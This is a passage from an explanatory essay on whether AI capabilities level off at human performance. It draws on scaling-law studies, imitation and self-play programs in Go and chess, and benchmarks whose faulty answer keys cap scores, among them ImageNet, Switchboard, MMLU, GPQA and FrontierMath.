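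In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same collection of text. On several tests, including MMLU and grade-school mathematics, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and improved steadily after that. The threshold remained when they used a smooth measure that gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer, so marking can't fully account for it. Models with the same loss also got about the same scores regardless of size, which supports Finnveden's central assumption, at least for models trained in the same way on the same collection.

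The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an abrupt rise in a score need not reflect an abrupt change in the model. Du and colleagues showed that some tasks have a real threshold in loss. In both cases, a flat score can suddenly start to rise without any warning in the loss, so a score that has stalled below or near human level hasn't necessarily reached a limit.

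### Predicting a particular score

The table above also suggests that forecasts could be improved by measuring loss on the test's correct answers instead of on general text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its Llama 3 models. Meta first fitted the relation between training compute and the loss on correct answers to ARC, the science test on which GPT-4 had done well. It then fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy, using older models to fill in the upper part. Together, the two fits extended the trend over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score.

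OpenAI also successfully predicted GPT-4's performance on a subset of coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But another trend reversed. Earlier models had got worse with size at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, while GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong forecast.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results to see how often such predictions are possible. They found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Performance on some tasks showed no clear trend, on others it jumped or got worse, and apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely alter the pattern. Llama 3's forecast therefore looks more like a good result on a suitable test than evidence that the method works generally.

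Average loss may also be the wrong quantity to start from. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on invented facts. After the initial learning phase, its average loss rose substantially, which normally signals that a model is getting worse, but its accuracy at recalling the facts stayed near its peak. In a second experiment, they trained small models on children's stories to copy a larger model's predictions, keeping only the larger model's K most probable tokens at each position. Lowering K made the average loss worse but improved the median loss, the value that half of the tokens fall below. The model that copied only the top five tokens had the worst average loss, but a language model acting as judge rated its stories the best.

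A few very improbable tokens can cause this. A student model that learns only from the top five tokens gives almost no probability to anything else, so its loss is enormous whenever the real text uses a rarer word. That raises the average loss but barely affects the median, and the student can still write a good story with common words. In both experiments, Guo and colleagues found that median loss followed task performance much more closely than average loss did. The models were small and the training was not ordinary pre-training, so it is unclear whether the median would also improve forecasts for frontier models.

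### Why a loss value doesn't fix a level of ability

Averaging is also a problem for the Direct Approach. At an excess loss of 0.00046 nats per token, a 10,000-token paper contains 4.6 nats of evidence. That evidence could be spread over thousands of slightly odd word choices, or it could all come from one token that determines whether the main result is positive or negative, if the model gave the correct value a probability of only 1%. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second case the model would usually reach the wrong conclusion.

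For the same reason, two models with equal loss can have different abilities. One might have learned more surnames and the other more algebra. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) shows that this can happen even when the training text is identical. In experiments on simplified languages, models that had reached the lowest possible loss still differed on later tasks, depending on their size and how long training had continued. Du and colleagues found that equal loss means equal scores, probably because their models differed little except in size and amount of text.

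Post-training weakens the connection further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 models on people's judgements of their answers. People preferred the answers of a finetuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even though the smaller model was much worse at predicting web text. A pre-training loss curve could not have shown how useful the smaller model would become, and it doesn't show how much other kinds of further training can improve a model.

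The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general objection in *AI scaling myths* (2024). They argue that scaling laws describe the decline in perplexity, which users hardly care about, and that no comparable law guarantees that larger models will gain the new abilities that matter to users. The objection goes slightly too far, because overall scores on large collections of tests have followed fairly regular curves, though those curves come from the test results rather than the loss.

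Narayanan and Kapoor direct the argument at people who expect scaling to keep producing new abilities. It applies equally to people who expect a ceiling, because a model's loss could level off while better sampling, tools or reinforcement learning kept improving its performance.

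## Chess and Go programs trained on human games

Imitation is easier to distinguish from ability in board games than in text. A program can learn from human moves much as a language model learns from human writing, but its strength depends on whether it wins, not on whether its moves look human. Elo ratings are calculated from players' results, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. Anywhere on the scale, a player rated 200 points higher should score about 75%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. The scale has no maximum like the 100% on an exam, although no player can do better than perfect play.

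### Learning Go from people and from self-play

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) compared two neural networks with the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games from KGS, an online Go server. The other, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing itself.

In self-play, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses those suggestions to explore 1,600 continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's top-ranked one. Training adjusts the network towards the move the search selected and towards the actual winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the training target stays stronger than the network's own play. The network trained on human games has a fixed target because those games don't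 improve.

On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero was the better player, and beat the human-trained program within its first 24 hours of training.

Silver and colleagues plot the human-trained program's rating without stating a figure, but we can infer an upper limit from the order in which AlphaGo Zero overtook other programs. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, passing the human-trained program first and then, after 36 hours, AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The human-trained program must therefore have levelled off below AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie, the best human player, at about 3,700. The human-trained program thus seems to have stopped at or below the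 level of the best human, though the comparison is approximate because the ratings come from different sets of games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days, nearly 1,500 points above Ke Jie.

This result fits a human-level plateau, but it doesn't test imitation alone, because both programs also used search when they played, and search adds a great deal of strength. Without it, the network from the 40-day run had a rating of only 3,055, well below Ke Jie's. The human-trained network would presumably have levelled off lower without search. On the other hand, its training games came from amateurs, so games by stronger players might have raised its level.

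Starting from human games did not limit a program to human level if it later trained to win. AlphaGo Master first learned from human data and then improved through self-play. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games and had a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero defeated it 89–11, but both were far stronger than any human player.

### Chess models that aim for a human rating

The chess program Maia was designed to play like people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted the network design of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which also plays chess. They trained nine models on games from Lichess, a free chess website, with one model for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000. (These ratings come from Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo, and aren't comparable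 with the Go ratings above.)

Each Maia model was best at predicting the moves of players near its own rating band, with a peak accuracy between 50.8% and 52.9%. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached at most 46.0%, and the traditional engine Stockfish at most 41.1%. Adding search, which makes a network much stronger, made Maia's predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

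More games of the same kind would probably not have made the Maia models superhuman. Each trained on 12 million games, and Leela needs no more than that to go from random moves to superhuman play. The difference is that Leela learns from its own games, which keep improving, while a Maia model learns from players who stay at about the same level.

A strong engine weakened to a human rating still does not play like a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited in how many moves ahead it could look. The strongest versions were generally the best at predicting human moves, even those of fairly weak players. A program with the same rating as a person may win as often but make quite different mistakes.

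*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later combined the separate models into one network that receives both players' ratings along with the position. Its average accuracy was 53.25%, about two percentage points better than the best of the original models. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original models.

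One network can therefore represent many levels of human skill and play at the level a user requests. But Maia-2's highest setting covers everyone rated above 2000, and the model has no setting for a player better than anyone in the data. A program that plays whatever move it predicts will make the mistakes it predicts, though Yudkowsky may be right that predicting a mistake can take more understanding than making it.

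### Programs that outplay their training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) present the main counterexample in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The models read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and were not given the board or the rules. The training data contained no ratings, so the models could not simply imitate the best players in the data.

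| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's rating at its lowest temperature |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 (about 1450 in one passage) |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No improvement over the best players in the data |

The models played better than the people in their training data only at low temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. At 0.5, a choice between two moves with probabilities of 60% and 40% becomes 69% and 31%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move.

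Zhang and colleagues prove that a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player it imitates, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have produced each example. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays as if a randomly chosen player made each move. Its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's score.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the chance of choosing Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated probability of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious mistake loses the game, so avoiding a few such mistakes can greatly improve their results.

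The improvement was large but stayed within the human range. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against a player rated 1000. But 1500 is roughly the average on Lichess, so the 1000 model rose from well below average to about average. The result refutes the claim that an imitator can never be better than everyone it imitates, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the world's best players would be better than all of them.

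### When mistakes cancel out

Sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the players in the training data. Suppose 100 players of similar strength face the same position, in which one move is good and four are blunders. The first column of the invented example below shows the case where the players err independently and their blunders are spread out. The second shows the case where most of the players who err fall for the same trap.

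| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Players who choose the good move | 40 | 40 |
| Players who choose blunder A | 15 | 50 |
| Players who choose blunder B | 15 | 4 |
| Players who choose blunder C | 15 | 3 |
| Players who choose blunder D | 15 | 3 |
| Model finds the good move at temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Model finds it at temperature 0.5 | 64% | 39% |
| Model finds it near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |

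In both columns, each player has a 40% chance of finding the right move. When their mistakes are independent, the right move wins the vote even though most players miss it, because no single blunder gets as many votes. When they share a mistake, the trap wins the vote, and adding more players who think the same way doesn't help. In that case, a low temperature makes the model worse than the people it learned from, because it falls for the trap every time.

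Zhang and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why the third model failed. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. They found that players' moves varied less in the training data with higher rating caps, as this explanation predicts. But they could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

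The limit may instead come from the network, which is small and isn't given the board position. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both finished near 1500, although the second learned from better players. If the network is the limit, a larger one might have exceeded the 1500 cap too. The results for these three models are consistent with both explanations.

The comparison to a vote is also looser than the table suggests, because after about 15 moves almost every game is unique and no group of players has faced exactly the same position. The network has to recognize that different positions call for similar moves, so some of its strength depends on how well it generalizes.

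Professional Go players share a habit of playing standard sequences of moves, called joseki, in the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero discovered several joseki on its own but eventually preferred variations that people had not known. A vote among professionals would not have corrected their habit, because it would have kept returning the familiar versions. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

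### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources: skill denoising (voting), skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers tested all three by training language models on simulated experts' writings about an invented world, so the models could not have learned the facts beforehand.

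In the denoising experiment, each expert was right about some facts and made random errors on the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

Skill selection uses differences in what people write about. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each scores 50%. If both write equally often about both fields, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 also scores 50%. But if nine out of ten texts in each field come from the specialist, the model's score is:

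0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

The model beats both without lowering the temperature, because it gives more weight to the person who is more likely to be right. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to be the source of each example. Selection can also overcome a misconception shared by all the non-experts, if the experts write enough about the subject. In the experiments, the model's accuracy was almost perfect when there were enough experts who kept mostly to their own subjects, even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts.

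Skill generalization means answering questions that no single source could answer. For example, if one expert knows who wrote a certain book and another knows where that writer was born, a model that combines the two facts can say where the book's author was born, though neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues found that this was much harder. A model with one billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, against 20% for a simple method that guesses from word associations. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37%.

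Letting the model write out the intermediate step, in this case the author's name, raised the score to over 60%. Each step is then a fact that some expert knew, so the model has to select the right fact at each step.

These results make it hard to defend a ceiling at the level of the best individual. A model could know more than any one person, make fewer careless mistakes and connect facts from different fields. Ord's view allows for the first but is less clear about the other two. A ceiling at the level of people's collective knowledge is more plausible, since the three methods work by correcting, choosing or combining existing human knowledge. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which a model would need to pass that ceiling.

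### Self-play curves and human strength

Self-play uses no human data that could set a ceiling, so it is a useful test of whether the human level is hard to pass for some other reason. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because changing the board size is an easy way to change the difficulty, and he tested boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

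On every board, the best models played no better than random until they had a certain minimum of compute. After that, their ratings rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, until they reached perfect play. A model with twice the compute of its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the time. The curves were smooth, although Jones had wondered whether they would jump suddenly when a model discovered an important idea.

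Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. They also showed that these straight lines are power laws in another form. In the Elo system, each player has an underlying strength, γ, and the expected score of player A against player B is:

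γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

The Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ), where γ is playing strength, so if the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength is a power law in compute. In both games, the exponent for compute was 0.55, or 220 Elo for each tenfold increase. The exponent for network size was about 0.88. In Connect Four, the trend for network size held until the models were within about ten Elo points of a perfect player. Neumann and Gros also found that a network's loss on test positions predicted its strength poorly, much as predicting human moves better did not make the human-trained Go network a better player.

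Neither study marks human strength on its curves. The ratings rise in a straight line from near-random to near-perfect play, so human strength must fall somewhere along that line unless humans play almost perfectly. They may well do so on a tiny Hex board, and the curve would then flatten near human level only because there was nothing left to improve.

Go is a better test because even the best people are far from perfect play. AlphaGo Zero's ratings were also anchored to games against human champions. Its training curve rose smoothly past AlphaGo Lee, which was about as strong as the best human, with no reported pause. In these games, at least, reaching human level has no visible effect on the improvement of a program that doesn't learn from people.

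### How far games resemble other work

AlphaGo Zero depended on two conditions that most work doesn't meet. It was given the full rules, so it could work out the consequences of any move without playing it in the real world. It could also score every finished game exactly. Exact scoring required some adjustment even in Go, because the rules people use are ambiguous when a game ends before the players have settled who controls each area. DeepMind trained the program with an unambiguous version.

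These conditions let the program learn from 4.9 million games in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. Nobody could run Ord's café that often. It may take decades to learn whether even one new railway route was a good choice, and people will still disagree about how to score it. Railway planning also lacks the opponent that self-play provides, which improves along with the program.

Mathematics and programming are the subjects most like Go that language models train on, because software can check the answers. When people judge the answers instead, a model may learn the mistakes those judges share.

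The voting mechanism extends beyond games more easily because it doesn't need a score. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Those answers were short, so many people could give the same one. But a hundred good plans for a railway might have no sentence in common, and choosing the most probable next word each time wouldn't necessarily produce the best plan.

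## Tests marked against human answers

The rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves, but for most AI tests, people write both the questions and the answer key. Scores on these tests often level off, and often near human scores. This pattern looks like the plateau Ord described, but a saturated test would also produce it.

### Labelling pictures

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, research groups competed each year on 1,000 of the categories, all training on the same set of about 1.2 million pictures. A program could offer five labels for each test picture. Its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which none of the five matched the official label.

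The figure usually given for human error on ImageNet, about 5%, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compares the 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, with two annotators. One, who had trained for the task, got 5.1% of the pictures wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The other got 12.0% wrong. Even the better annotator had trouble telling similar categories apart (120 of the 1,000 are kinds of dog) and sometimes didn't realise that a suitable category existed.

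In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94% and presented it as probably the first published result better than the human figure. The paper cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. The yearly winners' errors below come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

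| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Average yearly cut in error since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 36% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 21% |

The winners' error fell fastest in the year it dropped below the human figure, then fell at about the pace of 2010 to 2012. Five data points are too few to establish much, and the organisers retired the contest in 2017 because so little error was left to remove.

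Researchers kept using the pictures with a stricter measure, top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess, and they also began to check the labels. The original labellers had searched the internet for a category and asked people whether each picture showed it. A photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse therefore got a single label, depending on which search had found it. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues showed raters up to eight candidate labels at once and let them accept several. Measured against the new labels, the original ones were right 90.02% of the time, and two models did slightly better, with 90.54% and 90.55%. The original labels were therefore not much use for ranking models this accurate.

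Later gains on the original labels also carried over less to the new ones. An extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Beyer and colleagues traced part of the difference to models learning the labellers' habits. For pictures officially labelled "desktop computer", picking at random among the valid labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time.

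Other well-known test sets besides ImageNet also have faulty labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets. They had five crowd workers check each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches, and about 6% for ImageNet. On the mislabelled pictures, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often.

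### Transcribing telephone calls

Speech recognition has a similar history. In the Switchboard test, a system transcribes telephone calls between strangers, and the marker compares the result with a reference transcript:

word error rate = (words inserted + words deleted + words substituted) / words in the reference

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported error rates of 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM suspected that people could do better. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had three transcribers listen to each call several times and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 5.5% for IBM's system. Microsoft's group acknowledged in a follow-up, *Comparing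 Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), that human error on this task is "a moving target".

The choice of calls mattered even more than the choice of transcriber. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8%, and its system had an error rate of 10.3%. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, and that nearly all the training calls were similar to Switchboard's. The system's near-human performance on Switchboard therefore overstated how well it would transcribe new speakers.

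By 2022, the lowest published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%, from a newer IBM system. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct the reference transcript. Most of the corrections restored contractions, because a script had expanded every one, changing "I'm" to "I am", for example. With the corrected reference and some changes to the marking rules, the system's error rate fell to 2.3%. Under the new rules, the two best commercial human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%.

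That comparison is not quite fair to either side. The linguist could consult the human transcripts, but not the machine ones, when correcting the reference. But the IBM system received the calls already cut into short segments, while the people worked from whole recordings. People also tend to leave out stutters, and these omissions count as errors. If we ignore omissions, the IBM system still leads, with 98.1% of its transcribed words correct against 97.5% for the better human service.

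Nearly half of the published 4.3% therefore came from the reference and the marking rules. If IBM's 5.5% from 2017 included the same two percentage points, the system's real error would have fallen from 3.5% to 2.3%, a cut of about a third, while the published figure fell by only about a fifth. When marking error stays fixed, it makes up a larger share of the published figure as systems get better, so the figure understates their progress more.

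### Ng's explanation for slower progress

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has taught many engineers to expect progress to slow once a system outperforms people. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) gives three practical reasons. While a system is worse than people, its developers can get better labels from them. Developers can also ask how a person would have avoided a particular mistake, and change the system to do the same. Finally, they know that the best achievable error is no higher than the human error, which tells them roughly how much improvement is still possible. Much of this help disappears when people can no longer spot the system's mistakes.

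The other half of the explanation is that some error is unavoidable. Some recordings are too noisy, and some photographs too blurred, for anyone to make out. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error the Bayes error. KDnuggets' *How to Improve Machine Learning Algorithms?* (2017), a summary of Ng's teaching, states that human error is usually close to this limit, especially in tasks like seeing and hearing. If so, a system that passes people has little room left to improve.

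This argument depends heavily on which people count as the human level. In one of Ng's invented examples, an untrained person misreads 15% of X-ray images, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng would use the team's 2% to estimate the Bayes error, because the lowest achievable error can't be higher than a rate someone has achieved. A system with a 4% error rate would outperform each individual doctor in this example but could still halve its error.

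Ng also makes an exception for parts of a task, such as very fast speech, where a system that is better than people on average is still worse than they are and human help remains useful. His argument is consistent with systems going far beyond people on tasks where people are far from the Bayes error, and he says machines are already better at predicting delivery times and film ratings. The argument concerns perception tasks and methods that depend on human labels. It doesn't carry over easily to mathematics, where people are nowhere near the best possible performance and software can check the answers.

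When people label the test data, a person's "error" may only mean that they disagreed with whoever labeled it. In the newsletter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, Ng advises that if people score well below 100% on such a test, developers should improve the labels before trying to beat human performance.

### The ceiling set by the answer key

A faulty answer key puts a rough ceiling on scores. Suppose a share e of the items is faulty. Write a for the share of sound items that a system answers correctly, and m for the share of faulty items on which its answer happens to match the key. Then:

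score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

For a perfect answerer, a is 1. If every fault is a wrong answer in the key, the perfect answerer never matches the key on the faulty questions, so m is 0 and the score is 1 − e.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates e for MMLU, the exam covering 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject, and the paper estimates from this sample that 6.49% of all the questions contain errors. A perfect answerer should therefore score about 93.5%.

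Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the exam in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) and estimated that specialists would score about 90%. That is less than four points below the ceiling. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in 2022, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% in 2024. The curve through these scores flattens at expert level, but it would have flattened there even if the models had become perfect.

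The ceiling is soft, because some of the faults are unclear questions or questions with more than one right answer, and a model can still match the key on those. If a perfect answerer guessed at random among the four options on every faulty question, it would score 95.1%. The virology questions are an extreme case. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the ones they checked, so the simple formula gives a ceiling of 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, scored 60% on the whole set and 91% on the sound questions. Putting these numbers into the full formula gives:

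0.60 = 0.43 × 0.91 + 0.57 × m

so m is about 0.37. The model matched the key on more than a third of the faulty questions, which is better than random guessing. Some of those questions were probably answerable despite their faults. Memorisation is another possibility, which Gema and colleagues raise because models did as well or better on the faulty questions in formal logic and professional law.

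ImageNet is another example. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled its 50,000 validation pictures and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier estimate. Some pictures contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. If those are excluded, the paper's counts imply that a program giving only valid labels could match the original labels on at most 91.4% of pictures. The image-recognition network EVA-02 matches them on 91.33%.

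EVA-02 still makes mistakes of its own. It scored 91.38% when Volkov and colleagues marked it against their new labels, and it gets about 3% of the correctly labelled pictures wrong. Part of its score against the old labels comes from matching labels that are wrong, which the published counts imply it does on at least 1,370 of about 4,150 wrongly labelled pictures. Labellers made the training labels in much the same way as the test labels, so a network trained on them could learn their mistakes. General-purpose models depend less on the training labels, and GPT-5.4's score rose by five points when Volkov and colleagues marked it against the new test labels.

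These new labels will have mistakes too. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and they saw models' suggestions while they worked, which may have influenced them.

### Telling the causes apart

A score can flatten because of faults in the answer key, but also because the scale stops at 100%. If a system's error rate starts at 40% and halves every year, its score rises from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The yearly gains shrink from 20 points to 10, 5 and 2.5, so progress seems to slow even though the error rate keeps halving. The remaining possibility is a real limit in the models or in how developers train them. The table shows what a closer check should find for each cause.

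| Cause of the flat score | After experts correct the key | On a harder test of the same skill | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty key | Scores jump | Better models pull ahead again, if the new key is sound | Experts often side with the model |
| Scale ends at 100% | Scores barely change | Better models pull ahead again | Few, and still shrinking by a similar factor |
| Limit in the models | Scores barely change | Better models still score about the same | Plain mistakes that stronger models repeat |

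Even the last row would not show that the limit has anything to do with people. For that, the models' scores would have to cluster near the score of a particular group of people, on a test where much higher scores are possible.

Label faults explained a lot of the flattening on ImageNet, but not all of it. In the most thorough check of this sort, *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes by a large Google model on 20,000 pictures. The panel decided that 298 of them, or 44%, were correct, unclear or the fault of the original label. In the case that gave the paper its title, the model classified a picture labelled "dough" as "bagel". But about 40% of the other 378 answers were plain mistakes that someone who knew the categories would not have made.

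Those plain mistakes don't seem to mark a lasting limit. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models had made a serious mistake. Another strong model, which wasn't used to select the pictures, got 42 of them right. Part of this is a selection effect, since the pictures are hard for the four models used to select them and not necessarily for others. Most older and much weaker networks also got some right, but only between 10 and 25, well below 42.

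They also compared models with the best of the people who had labelled 1,000 of the pictures in an earlier study. The best model scored 98.6% and the person 97.4%. The model led on animals and other organisms, by 98.4% to 95.4%, but the person was slightly ahead on objects, by 99.0% to 98.8%. This matches Ng's exception, in which people are behind on average but still level or better on part of the task. Both scored so close to the maximum on objects that neither could have led by much more on this test.

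### Newer tests with more room

Since 2023, researchers have written much harder tests, partly because models were scoring near the maximum on the old ones. Only some of the new tests have a usable human baseline. Google itself reported the Gemini 3.1 Pro scores below in February 2026, and newer models may well have beaten them.

| Test | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 70% (experts in the subject) | 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
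| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% (average test-taker) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No baseline | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No baseline for the whole exam | 44% without tools (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

*GPQA* (2023), by Rein, Hou and colleagues, introduced a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that a clever outsider couldn't answer them by searching the web. Skilled non-experts with full internet access spent more than half an hour on each question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The Diamond set contains the 198 questions with the most dependable answers, on which the consulted experts agreed with the key and most non-experts failed. Choosing questions this way inflates the scores of the experts who took part, so OpenAI recruited new experts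 with doctorates, who scored 69.7%, according to its *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 39% on these questions. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 77% for o1, which put it above the experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% in February 2026. The score rose by 38 points in the first 18 months but only 17 points in the next 17 months, so the curve bends just above the expert level. But the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of 2.7 in the first period, from 61% to 23%, and by a factor of about 4 in the second, from 23% to 6%. The bend therefore seems to come from scores approaching the 100% limit.

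This result complicates the wider argument, because models passed the experts after developers had changed the training method, as Ord thought they might have to. OpenAI had trained o1 with large amounts of reinforcement learning, while its GPT-4o, which relied much more on imitation, scored only 51%. But the result can't show that imitation had reached its limit, because GPT-4o was well short of the experts and earlier models had still been improving.

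ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. The average test-taker solved 60% of the puzzles, and at least two people solved each puzzle. Leading models scored below 10% when the test came out in March 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% that December, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% two months later. These scores show no sign of a delay around the human average, as we would expect if that level were a barrier. They don't yet show whether progress levels off near the best human performance, since a panel of people that pools its answers gets 100%.

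### Faulty keys in hard tests

Harder questions are also harder to mark, and fewer people can check them. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and the problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, can take specialists weeks. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. Not every error does that, and the 42% includes the easier tiers, but a curve that levelled off around 60% could easily have been mistaken for a limit on AI's mathematical ability.

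When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected set, or 97.6%. The model then solved the last one, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Nobody has measured people on Tier 4. The nearest substitute is a 2025 Epoch AI competition on easier FrontierMath problems, in which teams of mathematicians and strong students solved 19% on average and 35% collectively. Any individual seems very unlikely to match Astra across all 43 problems in a reasonable time, although the specialists who wrote the problems could presumably solve their own.

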